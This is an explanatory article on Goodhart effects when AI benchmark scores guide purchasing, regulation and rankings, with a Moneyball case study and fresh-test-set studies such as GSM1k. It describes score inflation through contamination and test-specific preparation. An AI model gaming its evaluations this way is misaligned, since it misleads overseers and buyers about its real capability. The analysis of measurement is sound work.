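# Goodhart effects when AI benchmark scores are used for buying, regulating and ranking

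## Why selecting on a score can change what the score means

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A typical benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers, and a system's score is the share it answers correctly. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to become less informative once people use it to control or reward what it measures. Companies now use benchmark scores when deciding which AI systems to buy, regulators use them when deciding which to restrict, and public rankings use them to order systems. Developers therefore have much to gain from high scores, which may make a high score a less reliable sign of a good system.

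### From research tool to selection rule

Researchers use benchmarks to track their progress. The tests are cheap to run, every system gets the same questions, and the result is a number. This also suits people who must choose between systems they have no time to study. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critical studies and found that benchmark results are central to how companies release and market new AI tools. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, the puzzle test ARC-AGI.

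According to the same review, the European Union's AI Act also uses benchmarks to help show that "high-risk" systems are accurate, robust and secure, and to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco point out in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that a single overall score appeals to regulators, who want definite thresholds, and to organisations, which want to compare rival products on similar ratings. They add that such a score hides cases where a model improves in one respect and gets worse in another.

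In each of these uses, the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality one cares about. How good a proxy it is depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which the test measures what its makers say it measures. The gap between score and quality can be large, as with professional exams. Eriksson and colleagues relay an objection from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, and that such exams overemphasise what language models are good at. A buyer can still use an imperfect proxy as long as its link to quality is stable, but Goodhart observed a link that broke down when the authorities began to rely on it.

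### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money in order to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart's first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), acknowledges that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway. But he found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a throwaway line, based on some limited observation and no deeper theory. McIntyre's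 notes on the law's history (2000) repeat one explanation from a reference book of the time, that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, which lets business move out of whatever category the central bank is watching.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. He described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. In Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged children for a fee that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores, and an outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to items on the final test. In some police departments under pressure over their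 clearance rate, the share of crimes solved, officers left complaints unrecorded. Burglars caught in the act could also get lighter sentences by confessing to other burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed. Campbell's comparison of the vote count and the census in Chicago suggests that the use of an indicator causes the corruption. People distrusted the vote count despite its elaborate safeguards but trusted the census, which had few. Jobs and money depended on the votes, while hardly anything had depended on the census until shortly before he wrote.

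Two decades later, the anthropologist Strathern (1997) gave the familiar wording in *'Improving ratings'*, which is about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre notes that she was following an essay by Keith Hoskin from the year before. Her example was the 2:1, the second-highest class of British degree. The more everyone expects to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about the student who has it.

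The three statements differ, though people quote them interchangeably. Goodhart's is about a statistical relationship between two quantities and doesn't specify who or what breaks it. Campbell wrote about people being measured, and he identified a second harm, since in his cases the policing and the teaching got worse along with the figures. He also described corruption as increasing with the use of a measure, whereas Strathern's sentence treats a measure as either good or not. Campbell's version is probably the most useful for AI benchmarks, because a score can lose some of its accuracy and still be the best guide a buyer has. A Goodhart effect here therefore means any weakening of the link between a proxy and quality that comes from selecting or rewarding on the proxy, whether or not the link collapses.

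### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that weaken the link between a score and what it is meant to measure. These mechanisms often occur together.

The regressional mechanism requires only an inexact measure. If a score equals quality plus random error, picking the highest scores selects for both quality and lucky errors, so the winners turn out somewhat worse than their scores suggested. If fifty chatbots take a 200-question test, part of the top scorer's lead probably comes from lucky guesses. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four mechanisms because only a perfect measure avoids it.

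In the extremal mechanism, selection favors scores so extreme that the usual relationship between the score and what it is meant to measure no longer holds. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is too strong for it. Similarly, an AI model's accuracy on short questions may predict usefulness well among weak models but poorly among models that answer almost all such questions correctly and fail mainly on tasks that take hours.

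In the causal mechanism, someone who wants the quality acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, and that action breaks the connection between the measure and the quality. If a laboratory trains its model in multiple-choice technique, hoping to make it more capable, the score rises but the capability stays much the same.

The adversarial mechanism involves a second party with different aims, such as a vendor who trains its model on questions resembling the buyer's test to win a contract. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the other party already has its own purposes and exploits a measure it knows about from cases where the reward creates the motive. An example of the second kind is the (possibly legendary) story of the colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras. Buying and licensing rules for AI mostly raise this second kind of problem,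 since a rule that rewards a score gives developers a new reason to raise it.

Benchmark-specific preparation is work that raises the score by more than it raises quality. It may break no rule, but it becomes gaming when a developer does it knowingly to mislead whoever relies on the score. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is different because it can happen unintentionally. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, which can include published test questions. OpenAI disclosed that it had inadvertently included several standard benchmarks in GPT-4's training data, as Gasser and colleagues recount. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 check in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the programming-contest site Codeforces before 5 September 2021, but solved none of those added later. This check documents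 a loss of accuracy, but it is not by itself evidence that anyone was deliberately trying to raise the score.

### When effort follows the reward

A score can also become a worse measure of quality when every developer behaves honestly. The standard account comes from an economics paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which opens with a controversy over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

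In the simplest version an agent divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer cannot. Call the two amounts of effort *m* and *u*. Leaving out a term for risk that the division of effort does not affect, the agent's payoff is

payoff = *b* + *a* · *f*(*m*) − *C*(*m* + *u*)

where *b* is fixed pay, *f*(*m*) is the measured performance that effort *m* produces on average, *a* is the bonus per unit of that performance, and *C* is the personal cost of the total effort. Now move one hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one. The total, and so the cost, stays the same, while the bonus goes up. The agent gains from every such move, and for any *a* above zero ends up with *u* = 0.

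Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that, for a fixed wage, people will do a certain amount of work and divide their time as the employer prefers. If the job is also worthless to the employer when nobody attends to the unmeasured part, the best contract pays no bonus, even if the worker does not mind risk. They use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to observe. A builder racing for the bonus would skimp on care and helpful advice. An AI developer faces a similar choice when dividing engineers and computing power between a well-known coding test and something like a model's readiness to admit that it is unsure.

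The result is extreme because the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes. In the more general version of the model, the result depends on whether work on one task makes the other harder or easier. If it makes the other easier, a bonus on the measured task helps both, which strengthens the case for the bonus. This seems to be the central issue for AI benchmarks. Training a model to fix real software faults may well improve its programming in general, but training it to recognise the format of an exam probably improves little else. We can't tell from the theory which kind of training a given benchmark encourages.

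### A worked example

Suppose vendors' quality is normally distributed with a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 points), and the test adds normally distributed random error with a variance of 25. Scores then have a variance of 125, and quality accounts for 80% of it. A vendor scoring 20 points above the mean is therefore expected to be 0.8 × 20 = 16 points above it in quality, and the other 4 points are luck. This gap comes only from the regressional mechanism, because no vendor has changed its behaviour. A buyer who knows the two variances can correct for the error, and the top scorer still has the highest expected quality.

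Now suppose the vendors prepare for the test, some much more than others, and the points they gain also have variance 100 and are unrelated to quality. The variance of scores is then 225, of which quality contributes 100, so the expected quality of the same vendor falls to 20 × 100/225, or about 8.9. Preparation accounts for another 8.9 of its 20 points and luck for the remaining 2.2. The table shows the result for other amounts of preparation, along with the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen vendors is better, which would be 50% if scores were no more informative than a coin toss.

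| Variance of preparation | Expected quality of a vendor scoring 20 above the mean | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 85% |
| 25 | 13.3 | 80% |
| 100 | 8.9 | 73% |
| 400 | 3.8 | 64% |

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect a move down the table as the stakes rise. It models people who differ both in their natural level, meaning what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in how easily they can inflate their behaviour above that level. When the stakes go up, behaviour reveals more about the ability to inflate and less about the natural level. The paper also shows that letting additional observers see the same behaviour can make it less informative for the existing ones. If that carries over to benchmarks, a government that writes a research benchmark into a purchasing rule may make the benchmark less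 informative for researchers.

The harm in the table comes from differences in how much vendors gain from preparation. If every vendor gained 15 points, the order would not change, though a fixed pass mark would let weaker systems through. *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) examines a scoring formula whose inputs people can alter at a known cost. If everyone faces the same costs and shifts an input by the same amount, the statistician can subtract the shift. People still incur this cost, because anyone who stopped manipulating the input would look worse than the rest. If people differ in ways the statistician cannot see, this kind of correction no longer removes all the bias.

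The example also depends on preparation being unrelated to quality, which may well be wrong. If stronger vendors prepare more, with a correlation of 0.5 between quality and preparation, the higher scorer is the better vendor 81% of the time instead of 73%. If weaker vendors prepare more, with a correlation of -0.5, this falls to 65%. So evidence that developers have inflated their scores does not by itself show how much less accurate the ranking has become.

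### Poor tests and exhausted tests

A score can also mean little because the test was poor from the start, which is not a Goodhart effect because it happens whether or not anyone rewards the score. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image model that appeared to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy but was actually detecting the chest drains used to treat the condition. Its performance dropped by over 20% when researchers removed the images that contained drains. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, makes the same distinction in economics. The law concerns relationships that were real when the data were collected but depended on the institutions of the period, and spurious relationships are a different problem.

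Other tests become saturated, which means that every system gets nearly everything right. The small differences that remain are mostly error, so the test no longer separates good systems from very good ones. Either preparation for the test or real progress can cause saturation, and a narrow spread of high scores does not show which one did.

A fresh test set helps here. Its questions are made the same way as the originals, but developers could not have prepared for them. If scores drop sharply on new questions that are equally hard, preparation or contamination had inflated the old scores. If scores stay high, the systems can do that kind of task and the test is too easy. But a fresh set does not show whether the test was poor from the start, because new X-rays gathered in the same way would also contain chest drains. Checking that requires outside evidence of quality, such as how the systems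 perform in use.

Four questions help in analysing a particular case. What did the score measure, and how close was that to the quality people wanted? Who selected on the score, and what did developers gain from a higher one? How did developers change their behaviour? Did the score become a less accurate measure of the quality people wanted? The last two questions need separate evidence, because a strong incentive to prepare for a test does not prove that anyone did, and developers can prepare without making the test much less accurate.

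## On-base percentage in baseball: a measure that became a target

Baseball has unusually full public records of performance and pay. In the early 2000s, the Oakland Athletics won many games on a small payroll, partly by hiring batters with a high on-base percentage, a statistic most rivals neglected. A bestselling book then explained the method. Economists still disagree about how much other teams began to pay for on-base percentage. Their data also give some evidence on whether it became a worse predictor of winning.

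### What the statistic counts

A pitcher throws the ball to a batter, who tries to hit it and run to first base or further. A player who gets round all the bases scores a run, and the team with more runs wins. A game normally has nine innings, and in each one a team bats until three of its players are out, for a total of 27 outs. A batter can also reach first base without hitting the ball, by a walk, which happens when the pitcher throws four pitches outside the strike zone (the area over home plate where a batter can fairly be expected to hit the ball) and the batter doesn't swing at them.

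On-base percentage is roughly the share of a batter's turns, or plate appearances, that end with the batter safely on base:

on-base percentage = (hits + walks + times hit by a pitch) / (at-bats + walks + times hit by a pitch + sacrifice flies)

An at-bat is a turn that ends in a hit or an ordinary out, so a walk is not an at-bat. A sacrifice fly is a caught ball that lets a teammate score. Slugging percentage measures power, by counting how many bases a batter gains from hits:

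slugging percentage = (singles + 2 × doubles + 3 × triples + 4 × home runs) / at-bats

Both are usually written to three decimals, and a thousandth is called a point, so .340 is ten points better than .330.

The traditional measure of a batter was batting average, hits divided by at-bats, which leaves out walks, as does slugging percentage. Take two batters with 600 plate appearances each. One walks 40 times and gets 140 hits in the other 560, while the other walks 100 times and gets 125 hits in the other 500. Both have a batting average of .250, but their on-base percentages are .300 and .375, and the one who walks more makes 45 fewer outs, as many as a team gets in fifteen innings. Baumer and Zimbalist (2014), in *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market*, add that a walk sometimes advances other runners and that it tires the pitcher's arm. They also note that fans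 find home runs more exciting than walks, so teams may have had a commercial reason to pay for power.

### Oakland's bargain

In 2002 Oakland won 103 games, as many as the New York Yankees, on a third of the Yankees' payroll. *Market Efficiency of Statistics in Major League Baseball* (Rubin, 2013) recounts how Paul DePodesta, who worked for Oakland's general manager Billy Beane, looked for the statistics that correlated with winning. DePodesta concluded that a point of on-base percentage was worth three times as much as a point of slugging, and that players who were good at getting on base were cheap. Michael Lewis told the story in *Moneyball*, published in June 2003.

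The economists Jahn Hakes and Raymond Sauer tested both parts of this claim in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis* (2006). Audette (2020), in *A Replication and Cross-Validation*, reprints their main results. For the 30 major-league teams over the five seasons from 1999 to 2003, they estimated

winning percentage = 0.500 + 2.032 × (on-base percentage − opponents' on-base percentage) + 0.900 × (slugging − opponents' slugging)

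This equation accounts for 88% of the variation in winning. Over a 162-game season, a ten-point advantage in on-base percentage goes with about 3.3 extra wins, and the same advantage in slugging with about 1.5.

They then related the logarithm of each batter's salary from 2000 through 2004 to the same two statistics from the previous season, holding playing time, fielding position and contract status constant. A coefficient of 1 here means that ten more points go with about 1% more pay. Standard errors are in brackets.

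| | Winning, 1999–2003 | Pay, 2000–2003 | Pay, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-base percentage | 2.032 (0.183) | 0.842 (0.678) | 3.681 (1.598) |
| Slugging percentage | 0.900 (0.106) | 2.453 (0.338) | 2.175 (0.788) |
| On-base relative to slugging | 2.3 | 0.34 | 1.7 |

Up to 2003, on-base percentage contributed more than twice as much as slugging to winning but had about a third as much effect on players' pay. In the first season after *Moneyball* was published, on-base percentage affected pay more than slugging did.

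The 2004 figure comes from 340 players in a single season, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 6.8. If we treat the two pay estimates for on-base percentage as independent, the rise between them is about 1.6 times its standard error, a little short of the usual threshold for significance. The rise could therefore be partly due to chance, and it would take data from later seasons to tell.

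### Did teams go on paying for it?

Hakes and Sauer, in *The Moneyball Anomaly and Payroll Efficiency* (2007), extended the sample to earlier and later seasons. Their coefficients for on-base percentage, reprinted by Rubin, were 4.11 in 2004, 3.64 in 2005 and 2.09 in 2006, though the 2006 figure was not statistically significant. Audette reproduced the 2004 jump but found much lower coefficients of about 1.5 for 2005–08 and 1.1 for 2009–12, neither statistically significant. The coefficient then rose to 3.6 for 2013–17. Audette suggests that how much teams pay for a skill depends heavily on which players are looking for a team that year. *A New Test of the Moneyball Hypothesis* also concludes that teams were slow to adopt the book's methods and that sluggers still earned more than their contribution to runs justified.

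Players whose pay could hardly respond may muddy these results. The team sets a player's salary for roughly the first three years of his career, usually near the league minimum. Arbitration governs the next three or so, and a player becomes a free agent, able to take offers from every team, only after six years. *Moneyball After 10 Years* (Brown, Link and Rubin, 2017) found that the reward for on-base percentage rose for free agents. The economist Michael Wenz, who reviewed the paper for Baseball Prospectus, lists 2003, 2004, 2005, 2007, 2010 and 2011 as the years with a significant effect, compared with only 1998 in the seven years before 2003. The paper found no effect among players who had not yet reached free agency. Wenz found this puzzling because he thought arbitrators should have caught up within ten years.

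But studies of free agents have also produced conflicting results. Holmes, Simmons and Berri (2018), in *Moneyball and the baseball players' labor market*, studied free agents signing new contracts and found no closer link between pay and on-base percentage after 2003. They found a rising reward for power and concluded that the market had been efficient all along. Congdon-Hohman and Lanning (2017), in *Beyond Moneyball*, found no detectable reward for on-base percentage among free agents in 1998–2000 or 2002–07, but a substantial one in 2008–10. Their samples contain between 154 and 380 players, and the increase from 1998–2000 to 2008–10 is not statistically significant.

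Small changes in the sample can change the estimates a lot, partly because the two statistics overlap. Every hit raises both, and their correlation across players is about 0.7, so a regression cannot easily separate what teams paid for each. Rubin's undergraduate thesis, which preceded the 2017 paper, illustrates this. When he pooled free agents' contracts into two periods, the coefficient on on-base percentage rose from 2.7 for contracts starting in 1996–2002 to 6.3 for those starting in 2003–11, a highly significant change. His estimates for single years after the book range from −1.3 to 6.5, with no visible trend.

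Baumer and Zimbalist reduce the overlap by splitting batting into walk rate (including times hit by a pitch), batting average and bases per hit. They use 8,824 player-seasons from 1985 to 2012. One more walk per hundred plate appearances went with about 1.4% more pay in 1998–2002, and about 2.8% more in each of the next two five-year periods. They see this as a gradual change over decades with a temporary spike after the book, although their formal test for a shift between periods was inconclusive.

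Yashiki and Nakazono (2021) raise a different objection in *Moneyball Revisited*. They argue that a point of on-base percentage and a point of slugging are not comparable, because teams differ about twice as much in slugging (a standard deviation of 29 points, against 15 for on-base percentage). When they measure both statistics in standard deviations, slugging matters more for winning. Since pay shifted towards on-base percentage after 2003, they conclude that salaries may have become less efficient.

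The rescaling is reasonable, but I doubt that the conclusion follows from it.

A skill is underpriced if it has less weight in pay than in winning. Rescaling changes both weights by nearly the same factor, because individual batters also differ about twice as much in slugging as in on-base percentage. By their own estimates, on-base percentage in 1989–2003 had 0.96 times the weight of slugging in winning but only 0.14 times its weight in pay. In 2004–18 the two ratios were much closer, at 0.62 and 0.72. With salaries in dollars instead of logarithms, on-base percentage was overpaid in the later period, though by less than it had been underpaid in the earlier one. Even a perfect match would not prove that teams were paying correctly, since home runs may also sell tickets.

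Pay for getting on base probably rose over the 2000s, but the evidence that it jumped to the right level in 2004 and stayed there is weak. The book may not have caused the rise. Wenz mentions the steroid scandal, which could have made teams wary of expensive sluggers, and the spread of data and computing in many industries. The Boston Red Sox had already hired Bill James, the best-known advocate of baseball statistics, at the end of 2002.

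### A higher price or a worse measure

Players with high on-base percentages can stop being a bargain even if the measure stays as accurate as before. Suppose ten points of on-base percentage still add about three wins a season, but the batters who supply them now cost what those wins are worth. This repricing removes Oakland's advantage, but on-base percentage remains just as useful for choosing between two batters. If the measure had lost accuracy, the same ten points would be a poorer sign of how much a batter helps the team win, and teams relying on them would choose the wrong batter more often. Only a loss of accuracy can be a Goodhart effect, and the salary studies are almost entirely about repricing.

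Some of the same papers contain evidence on accuracy. In the seasons that Hakes and Sauer studied, a team's on-base percentage and that of its opponents together explained 82% of the variation in winning. Audette found that they explained 77% over 1999–2019. But the figure for slugging also fell, from 79% to 75%, so whatever made winning harder to predict did not affect only on-base percentage, the statistic that Oakland had made famous.

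Yashiki and Nakazono's estimates suggest a decline more strongly. The weight of on-base percentage in winning, in standard deviations, fell from 0.419 before the book to 0.267 after it, while that of slugging hardly changed. But this kind of weight can fall simply because teams have become more alike in on-base percentage, even if each point is worth as much as ever. That might well happen if they all pursue the same batters. The timing is also unclear, because Baumer and Zimbalist found a slight downward trend in the value of walks between 1985 and 2012, with no break around 2003. Their three batting measures together explained 81% of the variation in winning in 2008–12, compared with 77% in 1985–97. On-base percentage may have lost a little accuracy, but none of these findings ties the loss to teams paying for it. Strathern's remark that a measure ceases to be good once it becomes a target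 does not describe this case well.

### What the batters did

If batters had responded to the new rewards, one might expect more walks. Congdon-Hohman and Lanning give averages for three periods. The last two rows show figures for free agents per 502 plate appearances and exclude intentional walks.

| | 1988–90 | 1998–2000 | 2008–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-base percentage, whole league | .321 | .342 | .330 |
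| Slugging percentage, whole league | .379 | .430 | .412 |
| Walks, free agents | 40.1 | 42.9 | 41.8 |
| Strikeouts, free agents | 75.2 | 80.1 | 87.0 |

Walks and the league's on-base percentage both fell slightly after the book came out. Strikeouts, which are outs a batter makes by missing or not swinging at good pitches, continued a rise that had begun before the book. A more patient batter may well strike out more often, but so may one who swings hard for home runs.

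These averages cannot rule out a response. Baseball brought in drug testing in stages between 2003 and 2006, and Baumer and Zimbalist describe the years that followed as dominated by pitchers. The mix of free agents also changed, with far more of them on one-year contracts. Walks also depend on the pitcher. Once teams value walks more, they also gain more from pitchers who avoid giving them, so the league average could stay steady even as batters became more patient and pitchers more accurate.

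The evidence lacks a comparison of the same batters' choices, such as how often they swung at pitches outside the strike zone, as the reward for walking changed. *Workers' Responses to Incentives* (Congdon-Hohman and Lanning, 2013) comes closer by testing whether players shift their effort towards well-paid statistics in the season before free agency. Richard Paulsen, an economist at the University of Michigan, has linked longer contracts to lower output, which suggests that job security affects how hard players try. His finding concerns effort in general and does not show that anyone learned to walk more.

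### Why on-base percentage is hard to inflate

A batter can raise his on-base percentage only by reaching base more often, against a pitcher trying to prevent it. Reaching base is a large part of how teams score runs, so each time on base gives the team part of what it is paying for. The contractors in Texarkana, by contrast, could raise test scores by teaching the answers, because a correct answer on a test is only a sign of education. In terms of the four mechanisms, trying to raise on-base percentage mostly leaves its causal connection with winning intact.

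On-base percentage can still distort incentives somewhat because it counts a walk and a single equally. With a runner on third base and nobody on first or second, a single usually brings the runner home and a walk does not. A batter paid only for on-base percentage would have no reason to prefer the single or to hit for power. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of effort moving to the measured task, although getting on base is also useful.

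Teams can limit the problem by paying for more than one aspect of play. Wins above replacement, a broader statistic, estimates how many more wins a player adds through batting, running and fielding than a readily available substitute would. A study described by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2016) found that this statistic affected free agents' salaries far more than batting average or home runs did. A batter whose pay depends on such a measure gains little from taking a walk when a swing would have helped the team more.

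## Fresh test sets in image recognition and mathematics: when rankings survive inflated scores

A benchmark score can rise without any real improvement in the model. The most direct check is to retest the same models on a new test set built the same way as the original. Researchers have built such sets for two well-known tests of image recognition and one of school mathematics. Many scores fell, some by more than ten points, but the models mostly kept their order. Inaccurate scores are therefore a bigger problem for a regulator who sets a pass mark than for a buyer comparing two models, who needs only their order.

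### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled pictures, and a model's task is to name what each picture shows. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, often tuning their models against the same published test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images to test whether the models had overfitted, meaning they had adapted to the particular test images and would do worse on others of the same kind.

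They followed the original procedures closely. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out those that showed the right object. For CIFAR-10, two of the authors did the labelling that students had done for the first set. The new ImageNet test contained 10,000 images, and the new CIFAR-10 test contained 2,000.

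Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table shows ImageNet results for a few models, with each one's rank among all those tested.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
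| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

If overfitting had caused the drop, the later models should have lost most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images. In fact the better models, which were mostly the later ones, lost slightly less. On ImageNet the results lay close to the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in per cent, so each point gained on the old test went with 1.11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 it went with 1.69.

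With 10,000 images in the new ImageNet test, chance explains only about a point of the fall in scores. Recht and colleagues suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder. To test how much the choice of pictures could matter, they built three versions of the test from the same pool of photographs, varying how readily Mechanical Turk workers had recognised the object. In the main version, an average of 73% of the workers who saw an image had recognised the object, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. When the average was 85%, accuracy was only 3.2 points lower, and when it was 93%, accuracy was 2.1 points higher. A fairly small choice by the test's makers therefore moved the scores by about 14 points, even though all the pictures had correct labels.

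This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The original images had an approval rate of 71%, so by this measure the main version should have been no harder than the old test. Recht and colleagues also say they cannot rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's score on new images by about the same amount. But they found no sign that a decade of competition had favoured the wrong models.

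### A second arithmetic test

Contamination is a more serious worry with language models. In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8k, about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, which became a standard test of reasoning. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a fresh test set for GSM8k with 1,205 problems.

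The data company Scale AI, where the researchers worked, paid people about $180,000 in all to write and check the problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. A second person then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. The team also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8k, since models make more mistakes with large numbers. They kept the test private so that it would not end up in training data.

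ImageNet had shown that a new test can easily turn out harder by accident, so the team checked the difficulty in several ways. When 19 people tried to pick the one new problem from sets of five, they were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in fifteen minutes and 4.4 new ones, so the new test was if anything slightly easier. The team also tried models too old to have trained on GSM8k and found little difference between their scores on the two tests. But one of these models, GPT-2, got under 1% right on both, so its score could hardly have dropped.

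| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 |

Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lost little or nothing. Their developers may have taken more care to keep test questions out of the training data, or the models may have been so good at arithmetic that leaked questions did not matter. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the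 second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

The size of the drop depends on the prompt. When the team put different worked examples before each question, the drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and disappeared for Phi-3-medium. The pattern across model families stayed broadly similar.

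The ranking held up fairly well, though less well than on ImageNet. Among the 28 models that scored above 70% on GSM8k, Math-Shepherd fell from 12th place to 20th. In 31 of the 378 possible pairs of these models (8%), the model that scored higher on the old test scored lower on the new one. Some of these reversals are surely due to chance, since many of the models were within a point or two of each other. But a buyer who chose Math-Shepherd over Claude 3 Opus based on GSM8k would have picked a model that scored seven points lower on fresh problems.

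Contamination probably caused part of the drop in scores. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k test tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But Math-Shepherd's score dropped a great deal even though it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, or its training may have passed on hints about the solutions. Some developers may also have chosen the version of their model that scored best on GSM8k, but none of this is evidence of gaming.

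### Compass and certificate

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt uses results like these to defend benchmarks in general. He argues that their main scientific product is the ranking of models, not the measurement of any one model. In his essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he notes that statisticians advised researchers to keep their test sets locked away, but researchers put them on the internet for everyone to reuse. He writes that this should have made the scores worthless, yet the field made enormous progress by pursuing higher scores.

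Hardt argues that model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, although absolute scores often do not, even when the datasets are similar. Models that do better on CIFAR-10 mostly do better on ImageNet, and models that do better on ImageNet do better on many other image tests. Researchers built ImageNot from noisy web data to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

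So the same score can be good evidence for one decision and poor evidence for another. Ranking use means comparing scores to decide which system is better, and threshold use means deciding whether a system's score passes a fixed line. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* compares ranking use to a compass, which only has to point the right way, and threshold use to a certificate, which has to justify trust.

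Three hypothetical models, A, B and C, would score 80, 74 and 68 without any special preparation. The pass mark is 75, so only A should pass.

| | No preparation | Equal preparation | Unequal preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 88 (+8) | 80 (+0) |
| Model B | 74 | 82 (+8) | 77 (+3) |
| Model C | 68 | 76 (+8) | 82 (+14) |
| Order | A, B, C | A, B, C | C, A, B |
| Models that pass | A | all | all |

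With equal preparation, the buyer still picks the best model, but every model passes the regulator's mark. A regulator who knew about the eight points could fix this by raising the mark to 83. When preparation is unequal, the buyer picks the worst model, and changing the pass mark doesn't help because C passes any mark that A passes.

A pass mark can be unreliable even when no developer has prepared for the test. If a regulator in 2019 had required 75% on ImageNet, at least 30 of the models that Recht and colleagues tested would have passed on the original images and none on the new ones. Which result was right depends on how hard the images should be, and nobody had settled that because researchers didn't need to in order to compare models. Koyejo adds that a company unsure of a benchmark can try the system before committing to it, whereas a regulator often needs evidence in advance and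 faces developers who optimise for whatever threshold the rule sets.

### Practising the type of question

Hardt himself doubts that rankings of language models are as stable. In the ImageNet years, researchers generally trained their models on the same fixed set of images, so differences in training data were small. Developers of language models choose their own training data and often keep it secret. Hardt compares the result to a weaker student who crammed for an exam outscoring a better one who did not.

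A fresh test set does not reveal whether a model has practised the type of problem being tested. A model trained on thousands of arithmetic word problems will do well on both GSM8k and GSM1k, because both contain problems of that type. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and distinguish it from training on the test questions, which is widely considered wrong. They regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Some developers describe it openly. Qwen's developers mixed examples of instructions and answers into the main training data, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of data partly by how well trial models did on benchmarks.

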